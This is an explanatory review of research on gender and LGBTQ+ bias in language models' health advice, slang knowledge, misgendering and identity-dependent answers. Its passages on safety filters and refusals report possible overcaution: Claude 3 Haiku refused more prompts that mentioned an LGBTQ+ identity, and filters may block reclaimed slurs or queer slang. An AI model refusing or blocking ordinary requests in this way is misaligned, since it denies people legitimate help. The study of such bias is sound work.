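Most people with a prostate are men, whether "man" refers to sex or to gender identity. A model that gives a high probability to "a man" after "prostate" has therefore learned an accurate association, and a model that made all seven terms equally likely would be badly wrong about the population. On this view, what Hafner and colleagues call bias is accurate knowledge.

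In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues developed a method for removing the link between "woman" and "homemaker" from the numerical representations of words. They deliberately kept the link that pairs "he" with prostate cancer and "she" with ovarian cancer, because they considered it appropriate. Hafner and colleagues object that this assumes that no one with ovaries can be "he".

The usual reply is to list exceptions. Hafner points out that intersex people, transgender women and cisgender women with polycystic ovary syndrome can have high testosterone, and that this doesn't make them men. These exceptions are consistent with the statistic, since a good estimate already allows for them, but they matter because a chatbot has to put its estimate into words.

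Suppose that 99 percent of the people who ask about some organ are men, and that a model gives "a man" a probability of exactly 99 percent. At a temperature close to zero, it will write "a man" every time. Out of a million people who ask, 10,000 will read an answer that wrongly assumes they are men, even though the model's estimate was accurate.

A chatbot often doesn't need to guess a user's gender. Someone who asks when to start prostate screening needs advice for people who have a prostate, and that advice is the same whatever the person's gender identity. Defenders of sexed language would answer that "men" in such a text refers to a sex, and measuring probabilities will not settle that dispute. The base-rate objection does show that a strong link between a body part and a gender word is not always an error.

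It is a weaker defence of what a chatbot tells an individual. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), which stress-tests medical answers, reproduces a chatbot's reply about screening for a transgender man. The reply recommended cervical screening "if cervix present" and added that screening is "anatomy-based, not identity-based". The distinction was already in the question, so the reply doesn't show what the same chatbot would assume by default, but it does show that a model that has learned the usual pattern can still write an answer that doesn't depend on it.

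Removing gender stereotypes from a model while keeping facts about gender is hard. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) separated what they call factual gender, as when "woman" leads to "she", from stereotypes, as when "nurse" leads to "she". They searched Olmo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (also one of Hafner's 16 models) for the circuits that produce each kind of prediction. A circuit is a part of the network that can do a particular task largely by itself.

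The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit that infers gender from stereotypes could also infer it from pronouns on its own. When Veloso and Schütze switched off the neurons most relevant to stereotypes, the models also became much worse at factual gender, and some common bias tests did not detect the damage. They did not test body parts, and the two camps would disagree about whether the link between "prostate" and "man" is a stereotype or a fact. Still, a developer who tried to remove that link by switching off neurons would probably also lose some of the model's ability to handle ordinary English.

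Changing the question doesn't necessarily help either. People increasingly recommend physical descriptions as a neutral alternative to identity labels, according to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), but researchers have rarely checked whether these descriptions carry gender associations. Hafner's results suggest that some of them do for language models. A model probably still associates "a person with a prostate" with men, even when a user chooses the phrase to be neutral.

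### When the question leaves out the patient's sex

Many health questions have different answers for men and women, and people often don't mention their sex when they ask. For *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Sexual and Reproductive Health Questions*, Levy, Karver and colleagues (2024) collected 187 questions from the websites of Planned Parenthood and Columbia University's Go Ask Alice. The right answer depended on sex in 64 of them, and on age or US state in many of the rest.

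The researchers asked three chatbot models each of the 64 questions, once without any information about the user and once for each sex. They then converted the answers into numerical representations of meaning and checked whether the default answer was closer to the female or the male version. They also paid healthcare workers to judge which sexes each default answer was correct for.

| Model | Default closer to the female version | Judged correct for females | Judged correct for males |
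|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.9% | 98.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 57.8% | 93.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3-70b-chat | 62.5% | 95.3% | 75.0% |

The default answer to one question, "Why does my yeast infection keep coming back?", described vaginal itching and discharge. The model explained only to male users that yeast infections also occur on the penis.

The similarity scores are a crude measure, and for Llama-2 the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant. The human ratings are easier to interpret. Raters judged that a quarter of Llama-3's default answers failed male readers, a larger share than for Llama-2. But Levy and colleagues found that the healthcare workers who rated the answers did not associate pregnancy with people over 40, so the researchers rated the answers about age themselves and used the outside raters only for the questions about sex.

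The choice of websites also matters, because Planned Parenthood's blog deals mainly with female health. A model that answers a question about yeast infections as if a woman had asked it will usually be right about the user, just as in the prostate example. Levy and colleagues count this as bias because they think a good answer to an incomplete question covers everyone it might concern, so that users don't have to reveal personal details. That is a reasonable standard for a sensitive subject, although it makes answers longer.

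All three models are now old. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on somewhat newer ones in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*. They wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis, left out the sex, and told four chatbots to answer "male" or "female". At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70 percent of the time, DeepSeek 61 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36 percent.

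All four models always chose "male" for cardiology and "female" for psychiatry. This pattern may not hold more generally, because the study spread 50 cases over 44 specialties. Most specialties had just one case, which the researchers ran ten times per model. They also treated any departure from an even split as bias, but a forced guess might reasonably lean one way if a finding is more common in one sex, even when it points to the same diagnosis in both.

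When the researchers allowed the chatbots to abstain, GPT-4o mini declined to guess every time, Claude in 84 percent of cases, Gemini in 80 percent and DeepSeek in 58 percent. So the strong lean in the first experiment came partly from the instruction to choose. Real users rarely force a chatbot to name their sex, but they don't usually tell it that it can abstain either. An answer can also assume a sex without stating it, as the one about yeast infections did.

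### When the answer ought to depend on sex

Chatbot answers about heart disease would lose useful medical information if they left out differences between the sexes, although that would be the easiest way to avoid assumptions about sex. During a heart attack, women are more likely than men to have fatigue, nausea or back pain instead of the classic chest pain, which often delays the diagnosis. In men, erectile dysfunction can be an early warning of heart disease.

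In *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases*, Khan and Vaidean (2026) took seven leaflets from the first page of Google results for "how to prevent a heart attack". In August 2025 they had GPT-4 rewrite each one for a 55-year-old man and for a 55-year-old woman, and told it to include clinically established differences between the sexes. They scored every version on a 10-point checklist of such differences.

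The originals had a median score of 3. Those from the CDC and Britain's National Health Service scored 0 because they contained nothing specific to either sex. The median rose to 10 in the versions for women and 7 in those for men, although the improvement for men was not statistically significant in a sample of seven. The new versions were about as easy to read as the originals.

Four of the seven leaflets for men did not mention erectile dysfunction. Khan and Vaidean write that GPT-4 left it out despite explicit prompting, but this is a little unfair, since the prompt asked for risk factors more common in men and did not name erectile dysfunction. The scores for the men's leaflets are also not very reliable, because a second rater agreed with the first hardly more often than by chance.

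GPT-4 also added unrequested claims about men and women. It wrote that men are more likely to "bottle up emotions", and three of the leaflets for women described women, without evidence, as more stressed or more affected by stress. The Mayo Clinic's original had suggested housekeeping and gardening as exercise. GPT-4 kept both suggestions for women but dropped them for men, while still suggesting that men walk the dog and take the stairs.

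The prompts specified only a sex and an age and asked for biology. GPT-4 supplied much of the biology and added gender roles. This is probably the clearest example so far of the link that Hafner and colleagues were looking for, and it appeared in text written for patients. However, the evidence is limited to 14 leaflets from a model that was already old, and Khan and Vaidean did not have a clinician check the facts. An editor could quickly delete the mentions of housekeeping, but the missing warning about erectile dysfunction is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

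## Dated terms, community slang and pronouns

The problem with GPT-4's heart leaflets was what they added about men and women. A chatbot can also get a single word wrong, such as by using a term that the people it describes have mostly dropped or a pronoun they don't use. The same wrong word can have any of several causes.

### Four routes to a wrong word

Sometimes older usage outnumbers newer usage in the training text. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) used a search tool to find a 2015 blog page about "true transsexuals" in FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training language models. One page doesn't show how common the word is, but the same effect appears in tests. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to define "ace". It described great success or skill but left out the newer meaning, short for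 asexual (feeling little or no sexual attraction).

A model's knowledge also stops at a date. *Dated Data* (2024) tested several models on New York Times articles, month by month, and found that their predictions got worse from early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in their training text. For example, if someone asks a model with a cutoff of September 2021 how the current DSM refers to a patient recorded as male at birth, it might answer "natal male". That was right for the 2013 edition but not for the 2022 revision. A chatbot that can search the web could avoid this mistake, provided it runs a search for that question.

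The third route is repeating the user's own term. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), any token in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely to appear in the answer. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, the models adapted to the users' wording more than the users adapted to theirs. The effect can be small. In everyday dialogues, human replies scored 0.76 for the novelty of their words and replies from the largest Llama 3 chat model scored 0.73, according to *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025).

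The closest real example comes from research on addiction. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports that Wang and colleagues found chatbots often used "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user had done so. A hypothetical equivalent would be a chatbot answering "Can a transsexual donate blood?" with a sentence that begins "A transsexual can donate blood if". A user's opinions can also carry over into the answer, as Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) found with slanted questions about puberty blockers in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*.

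A chatbot is not always wrong to repeat a dated term. A community-run glossary reproduced in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) defines "trans" as short for "transgender or transsexual". Some people call themselves transsexual, and it would be presumptuous for a chatbot to correct them.

Medical and legal writing keeps older vocabulary for a long time. Staff copy stigmatising terms such as "drug addict" from one entry in a patient's record to the next, according to *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*. Clinical writing also still uses "HIV infection". In law, the UK's Equality Act 2010 refers to a "transsexual person", where most current style guides would use "transgender". If a user asks whom the Act protects from discrimination over gender reassignment, a chatbot might answer "transsexual people".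 That is accurate as a quotation, but the word would sound dated if the chatbot then used it for the user's colleague.

### What models know about slang

Denitto and Savoldi's question about "ace" was part of a larger test. They compiled 118 terms used in LGBTQ+ communities and searched for them in 185,795 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where the public defines slang. The search produced 3,184 sentences. They discarded 1,833 because the term had an unrelated meaning, as "bear" and "tea" often did, and 327 because the content was harmful or vulgar. The remaining 1,024 sentences covered 77 of the terms.

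The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout for definitions. They gave each model either the term alone or the term with its sentence, and told it to act as either a language expert or an expert in queer internet slang, which made four conditions.

The four models got nearly the same automatic scores. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, they all scored 0.85 or 0.86 in every condition. On ROUGE-L, which looks for the same words in the same order, they scored between 0.14 and 0.18. The "human" scores in the paper are higher, at 0.91 and 0.48, but they come from comparing each reference definition with two shorter versions of it written by GPT-5.5. Someone who wrote a definition from scratch would probably score lower than that too.

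Denitto and Savoldi also checked 200 answers by hand, 50 for each row of this table.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term only, language expert | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term and sentence, slang expert | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term only, language expert | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term and sentence, slang expert | 90% | 10% | 0% |

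Some of the answers marked incorrect are reasonable. A person with no hint that the question was about slang might also define "ace" as skill, and the prompt discouraged the models from listing several meanings. The same goes for "fruity", which Claude defined without its slang sense of "gay". But Llama 4's answer for "afab" was a real failure, because it invented an unrelated meaning for an established abbreviation of "assigned female at birth".

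The better results are also hard to interpret because the second prompt added both an example sentence and a mention of queer slang, and either could have helped. An example sentence can also reveal a term's meaning. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" when given the word alone, but both worked out its meaning from the sentence.

Claude may also have benefited from having memorised some of the sentences. In a separate quiz, the researchers mixed original sentences with slightly altered copies, and estimated from Claude's choices that it had memorised 57 to 62 percent of the originals. The highest estimate for any other model was 17 percent. Memorising a sentence would not have supplied the answer, because the reference definitions didn't come from Urban Dictionary, but it could have made the word more familiar.

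With context, most of the remaining mistakes were about tone and background. Llama 4 explained "bi panic" as alarm at a threat to one's own bisexuality, although people generally use it as a joke about being flustered by attraction. Other answers left out a term's origin in Black or Latino queer communities, or that it can offend when outsiders use it. A user who only wants to understand a message could do without these details, but someone who asks a chatbot to write in slang could embarrass themselves.

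### Hostile replies and overactive filters

A model can interpret a word correctly and still respond badly to the person who used it. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) looked for this problem in replies from seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. A classifier scored each reply on 28 emotion labels, such as approval, annoyance and neutral.

The first experiment tested heteronormative language, which treats heterosexuality and traditional gender roles as the norm. Tint gave the models 500 posts from X, half of them heteronormative, and then 1,398 pairs of equivalent Quora questions, one heteronormative and one not. On average, the models replied more neutrally to heteronormative prompts and more emotionally to the others, with a bigger increase in positive emotions than in negative ones. Tint attributes this to heteronormative prompts more often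 triggering safety responses, in which the model declines to answer or corrects the user.

GPT-4o chose the more heteronormative question in each Quora pair, and some of its choices are odd. For example, it chose "Why do people hate Hillary Clinton?" When asked to answer that question, GPT-4o refused to give reasons, but this was probably caution about a politician and had little to do with sexuality.

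In the second experiment, Tint converted 57 slang terms into numerical representations and measured how close 500 other pairs of Quora questions were to them. In all seven models, questions closer to the slang tended to get more negative and less positive replies. Tint concludes that safety training has reduced open bigotry but left a bias against queer slang.

The evidence for this is weak. Tint did not select questions that contained slang, so many may have had none. The two questions in a pair could also differ in topic, and the one closer to the slang may have been about a more upsetting subject. The standard version of the distance formula Tint used has to estimate how all 384 numbers in each representation vary together, and 57 examples are too few for that. Tint acknowledges that the models might react the same way to any slang. It would be more convincing to ask the same question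 both with the slang and in standard English, and to repeat this with slang from other groups.

Tint also suspects that safety filters penalise reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group now uses for itself. Many filters estimate from the wording how likely a text is to be abusive and block it if the estimate is too high. If most of the examples of "dyke" in a filter's training data were insults, the filter might block a message such as "I'm a dyke and I need a doctor who is comfortable with that" (an invented example). Dorn and colleagues, cited by Tint and by Denitto and Savoldi, found in 2024 that language models were biased against gender-queer people's language when detecting harmful speech. Developers also filter training text, where the same mistake would remove ordinary community writing.

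Neither of the two newer studies measured how often this happens. Tint scored the tone of replies and did not count blocked messages. Denitto and Savoldi kept reclaimed words only where the friendly intent was clear, because Urban Dictionary has no reliable information about who wrote an entry. This excluded ambiguous sentences, which filters probably get wrong most often. Filters have the same difficulty judging intent, since the same sentence can be a joke between friends or an attack by a stranger, and allowing every reclaimed word would also let abuse through.

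In Chang and colleagues' medical test, Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer three of the 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQ+ identity and none of the 17 that did not. This is weak evidence that mentioning an identity makes a refusal more likely, because if three refusals fell at random among the 38 prompts, all three would land in the first group about 16 percent of the time.

### How a misgendering test works

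Misgendering means referring to someone with pronouns or titles that do not match their gender identity. Tests of language models usually check only whether the model uses the pronouns specified in the prompt. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) introduced an early large test of this kind. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", describes Aamari as very stoic, and leaves a blank before "rarely showed any emotion". The right answer is "Xe", but the model GPT-J chose "He".

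The researchers used 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight newer sets such as "xe" and "ze", often called neopronouns. For each blank, they calculated which of the 11 possible pronouns the model assigned the highest probability. With 500 names, 50 sentences and different ways of stating the pronouns, they had about 3.8 million test items.

On average, the models were right 75.9 percent of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2 percent for "they" and 7.7 percent for the newer pronouns. The last figure is slightly below the roughly 9 percent expected from guessing at random among 11 options, because the models tended to choose familiar pronouns.

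These results come from older pretrained models such as GPT-2, T5 and the first LLaMA. None had more than about 7 billion parameters, and none was a chatbot. Even among these models, scores for "they" varied widely around the average. Meta's smallest OPT model scored 21.2 percent, and the largest OPT model tested scored 94.2 percent.

The rarity of newer pronouns explains part of the pattern. C4, the collection of web text on which Google trained T5, has about 220 times as many documents containing "he" as documents containing "xe". Even the low counts for newer pronouns are too high, since a search for "co" also finds abbreviations of Colorado. But "they" appears in more C4 documents than "he" does. Models seem to have difficulty with "they" because it usually refers to several people, so a model has seen many fewer examples of it for one named person.

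In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the pronouns.

| Model | he | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2023 models | 75.4 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 46.5 |
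| DeepSeek-V3 with worked examples in the prompt | 77.9 | 99.7 | 92.6 |

DeepSeek-V3's first row can't be explained by ignorance of unusual pronouns, because it did even worse on "he". It probably misunderstood the task or the expected form of the answer, and the examples cleared this up. (The first row of the table comes from the original paper. Tang and colleagues misquote its score for "they" and wrongly include ChatGPT among the models it tested.)

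By mid-2025, strong chatbots could follow a stated pronoun in a short exercise. Weaker models still had trouble with newer pronouns, and *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that many replaced them with "he" or "she". Other misgendering tests have the model write freely instead of filling in a blank, and *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) examines whether the different methods produce the same results.

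### Rewriting longer texts

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested message rewriting, which people ask of chatbots more often than filling in a blank. The researchers, who work at Apple, had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts, averaging 66 words. Each text is mainly about one person, identified by a name, job, title or family relationship. It refers to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun for them.

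In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to identify the pronouns in the rewrites and checked its output by hand. A rewrite failed if it changed the person's gender, which they call misgendering, or added a gendered pronoun that was not in the original, which they call gendering.

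When the original contained "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5 percent of the time. But they commonly added "he" or "she" when the original had "they" or no pronoun. The added pronouns followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. When a description suggested neither gender, the models added "he" more often than "she".

Gemini called a social worker of unstated gender "her" and "the nice lady". In another text, a Mrs. Thompson had "their" plans ready for the next day. GPT-4o wrote "she" in its own sentences but left "they" unchanged in a quotation from a colleague.

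Whether it was an error to call Mrs. Thompson "she" depends on the standard. The ProText rules count it as one because the original used "they". Many readers would think "Mrs." is reason enough to write "she", particularly if the original had no pronoun, but the rules count that as a failure too. Titles and family terms had the highest failure rates, which is unsurprising if a rewrite fails for calling somebody's husband "he". The results for jobs are better evidence of stereotyping, because "social worker" doesn't indicate a gender.

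The models also made assumptions about couples. One message mentioned that Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", apparently because it assumed that anyone with a husband is a woman. In another, the writer was looking forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and Gemini made the writer a man. Gemini also sometimes read "they" as plural, and changed one new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, to "the Jacksons". These and similar errors affected 2.2 percent of the data, and the researchers did not count them in the main results.

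Occasionally the models used a neutral pronoun instead, changing "he" to "they" for a male florist and a male hairdresser. They never did this for someone whose job fitted the gender stereotype. The researchers did not count these changes as misgendering, though they accept that some people would.

ProText has no newer pronouns because none of its writers used them. Its texts also had to be harmless so that safety filters would not reject them, so it can't be used to detect overactive filtering. The failure rates come from only two prompts and two models that are now old, so they may not apply to current chatbots.

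### Missing knowledge or habit?

If a hint that does not contain the answer is enough to fix a mistake, the model probably had the knowledge already. DeepSeek-V3's jump from 24.0 to 99.7 percent on "they" fits this description, since the examples were about other people. Claude's improvement on slang is less clear, because it may have learned the meaning from the sentence. The error on "lesbotorium" and Llama 4's invented meaning for "afab" both look like missing knowledge. The error on "ace" more likely comes from a tendency to choose the most common meaning.

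In the older pronoun failures, the prompt often listed all five forms of "xe", so the models did not need to have learned them beforehand. They still had to put each form in the right place, and they had been trained on few examples. With 20 worked examples, LLaMA-7B improved from 16.5 to 64.7 percent on the newer pronouns, but its score for "they" fell from 92.5 to 80.7 percent.

The effect of names is stronger evidence that the models choose pronouns out of habit. In the 2023 test, when the prompt specified "he", the models used the right pronoun 92.1 percent of the time for people with typically male names and 34.7 percent of the time for people with typically female names. The models could produce "he", but a typically female name usually outweighed the instruction.

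Tang and colleagues found traces of this in newer models with a reverse test, in which the model read a sentence and inferred the person's gender from the pronoun. For "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" 98.5 percent of the time when the name was male, but only 41.7 percent when it was female. GPT-4o answered "male" 98.2 percent of the time with female names. Claude's other answers could have been "female" or "non-binary", and "non-binary" would be an understandable guess for someone with a woman's name who uses "he". The answer key is also questionable, because it treats everyone who uses "xe" as non-binary. Hossain and colleagues had warned against inferring gender identity from pronouns.

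GPT-4o's treatment of Mrs. Thompson also looks like a habit, since the model copied "they" correctly within the quotation. The addiction labels are probably a habit too. Wang and colleagues reduced them by changing the prompt, which would not have worked if the models had lacked alternative terms. The results were still inconsistent.

None of these studies tested whether a model that uses a dated LGBTQ+ term can give the recommended one when asked. A researcher could ask the model which term a named style guide recommends, then ask an ordinary question that calls for that term. If the model gave the recommended term in the first answer but the dated one in the second, a reminder in the system prompt might be enough to correct it. If it got both wrong, it would need newer training text or a way to look the term up.

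## How advice changes when a person's identity is stated

A chatbot can use all the recommended words and still give a gay man different advice from a straight man with the same cough. A reader can't detect this from a single answer, so researchers compare answers to matched prompts, which are identical except for one detail.

### Changing one detail

In one pair of prompts, Chang and colleagues asked which illnesses could explain two days of coughing and a runny nose in "a gay man", and then in "a man". Both answers should list the same illnesses, since sexual orientation has no bearing on a cold. If only the first answer mentions sexually transmitted infections, the word "gay" is the likely reason.

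But chatbots also change their answers when a question is merely reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent. The difference is about seven questions, so this test gives no reason to think that gender mattered more than wording.

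An earlier study had reported that gender and writing style affected treatment advice. In a reanalysis that allowed for models' ordinary sensitivity to wording, only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. The same method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence stating that the patient "identifies as heterosexual" or "identifies as homosexual". The heterosexual version serves as a control, showing how much an extra sentence by itself affects a model's output. They tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and three of them on open-ended ones.

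| Model and format | Accuracy with no added sentence | Change with "heterosexual" (points) | Change with "homosexual" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B, multiple choice | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, multiple choice | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1, multiple choice | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1, open-ended | 69.3% | −0.6 | −3.8 |

Eight of the nine models also did slightly worse with "heterosexual", so part of each drop probably has nothing to do with being gay. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the two sentences was statistically significant only for OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. The open-ended result for GPT-5.1 is more worrying because it is significant, the model is fairly recent, and people don't usually ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

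In one open-ended case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the case also described the patient as "homosexual", the model attributed the kidney failure to HIV, though nothing in the case suggested HIV. Testoni and Calixto measured the model's confidence by how consistently it repeated an answer, and that confidence stayed high. A clinic that sent only the uncertain answers to a doctor would have missed this mistake.

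### Medical answers with and without an LGBTQ+ identity

Chang and colleagues' evaluation, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in September 2025, is much smaller but covers questions that matter particularly to LGBTQ+ patients. Medical students and specialist clinicians wrote the 38 prompts as one-line questions or invented clinical notes, with and without mentioning an LGBTQ+ identity. The researchers submitted each prompt once to the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Stanford Medicine's own GPT-4 service.

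Medically trained reviewers, who did not know which model had written an answer, marked it as inappropriate if it was unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. Depending on the model, they judged 43 to 62 percent of the answers to prompts with an LGBTQ+ identity inappropriate, and 47 to 65 percent of the others. By this measure, the models did badly on both sets of prompts, and no worse on those with an LGBTQ+ identity. Inaccuracy was the most common fault in both sets.

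The kinds of errors differed more than the number of errors. When a transgender man asked whether testosterone would make him infertile, Gemini answered that the drug would suppress his sperm production and suggested freezing sperm first. He doesn't produce sperm, and advice about freezing eggs would have been useful. The model seems to have inferred his anatomy from the word "man".

Another prompt was a psychiatric note about a 26-year-old transfeminine patient, recorded as male at birth, who used "she". The authors had written her symptoms to fit histrionic personality disorder, which involves dramatic, attention-seeking behaviour. Claude ranked borderline personality disorder first for her but did not list it for the male patient in the paired note. The reviewers thought it reasonable to include the diagnosis but not to rank it first. Only the first note seems to have described a stereotypically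 feminine appearance. If so, the patients differed in more than their identity, which makes the comparison weaker evidence of bias.

The pair about the cold offers a clearer comparison. The answer about the gay man included advice to "be honest" about his symptoms, and the answer about the other man did not. In a longer version of the case, Claude cited the patient's "history of multiple male sexual partners" as a reason to consider COVID-19.

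Models tend to give too much weight to any detail in a prompt, especially an early one. GPT-4o, for example, recommended a heart test for a healthy student partly because his notes mentioned an interest in cardiology. The word "gay" may change a model's advice partly for the same reason, and not only because of prejudice in the training text. The patient gets irrelevant advice either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

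Chang and colleagues also found the opposite fault, in a case where the person's identity should have changed the advice. None of the four models suggested doxycycline for a bisexual man who had recently had sex without a condom. Doxycycline is an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections if gay and bisexual men take it soon after sex.

Larger studies have concentrated on referrals to mental health care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. According to this summary, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQ+ subgroups than for other groups. Chang and colleagues describe the same result as six to seven times more often than was clinically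 appropriate, so the gap between the groups is uncertain.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a smaller effect in 136,000 answers from ten models. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for Black transgender women as for the comparison group. If, for example, 20 percent of comparison patients got that recommendation, about 27 percent of Black transgender women would. The odds rose about as much for patients described as poor or unemployed, so the models may be reacting to signs of disadvantage in general.

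### Mental health questions

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, tested a newer chatbot, ChatGPT 5.3, on requests for psychological help. They took 50 real questions from Counsel Chat, a collection of questions to therapists, and made three versions of each. One was unchanged, one opened with "I identify as straight", and one opened with a statement such as "I am a lesbian". In March 2026 they put every version to the chatbot in three separate chats, which produced 450 answers.

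The table gives the number of questions, out of 50, for which at least one of the three answers had the feature.

| Feature | Original | Straight | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the user's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Dwelt on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Treated the user unfairly because of identity | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gave an incomplete answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

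Since one answer in three was enough to count, these figures overstate how often a user would notice the problem. The share of individual answers that dwelt unnecessarily on an LGBTQ+ identity could be from 6 to 18 percent. By contrast, ChatGPT almost always ignored a statement that the user was straight, and when someone with the winter blues mentioned it, ChatGPT replied that it made no difference to the advice.

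When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested that many gay men habitually use humor "as a social shield", although nothing in his question pointed to this. It told another man, who was depressed because of chronic pain, not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man". Callihoo and colleagues classified the second answer as discriminatory, which seems a strong word for well-meant, if presumptuous, advice.

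ChatGPT gave an arguably worse, incomplete answer when a lesbian asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. In all three chats, it comforted the mother but gave practical advice only after she asked again. When the question left out her sexual orientation, it gave the advice in its first reply. For most questions, however, the practical advice was much the same in every version.

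In one unchanged question, a woman asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop, and whether her medication could be causing them. ChatGPT replied that being bisexual isn't something that needs to "stop", although she had not mentioned her sexual orientation. The reply addressed sexuality instead of a medical question that may have been urgent.

The app's memory may explain the error, since it can carry details from one chat into the next even when the user opens a new window. The researchers used the default settings, and some of their other prompts were written as if by bisexual users. If memory was the cause, the app mixed up the test users and the error had little to do with prejudice, though a real user would find it nearly as alarming.

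### Models that reject prejudice when asked

ChatGPT's additions were visible in its answers. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, instead looked for bias in choices a model can make without mentioning any prejudice. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and Llama 3 70B, in English and Spanish. When asked directly, the models rejected the idea of attributing good qualities to cisgender people and bad ones to transgender people, and agreed that a clinic should not give either group priority.

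The researchers then gave the models lists of five positive and five negative words and had them attach each word to "cisgender" or "transgender". The bias score is

(share of the "transgender" words that are negative) + (share of the "cisgender" words that are positive) − 1

Suppose a model attaches four negative words and one positive word to "transgender", and the other five to "cisgender". Its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of zero means no preference, and 1 means the model attaches every negative word to "transgender". Most scores were above zero in both languages, particularly for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

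Some of these associations may not be hostile. The words about risk include "harassment", "assault" and "suicide", and a model might link them to transgender people because its training text includes reports that they are often victims of violence. That explanation doesn't account for the words about truthfulness, such as "fake" and "deceitful". The models also could not answer that a word suited both groups or neither.

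In a second experiment, the researchers had the models choose which of two invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender, should go first in a clinic's queue. They gave the models each patient's name, age, sex recorded at birth and gender identity. They used 100 pairs and presented each in both orders. The GPT and Gemini models favored transgender patients for HIV services, tests for other sexually transmitted infections and mental health care. Most models favored cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care.

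GPT-4o's stated reason for one choice was that a cisgender woman matched the "typical patient demographic" of a gynaecology clinic. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but this is irrelevant to the order of the queue, because a transgender man already waiting there presumably needs the appointment too. This is the same base-rate argument as the one about prostates, and here it could delay someone's care.

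When both patients had equally urgent symptoms, the preferences weakened but did not disappear. Asking for an explanation often reduced the bias in gynaecology, but in mental health it moved even more appointments to transgender patients. GPT-4o's explanation for one such choice was the "unique mental health challenges" that transgender people face. This reason is sympathetic, but it depends on the assumption that a transgender patient is in a worse state than the other person in a crisis service.

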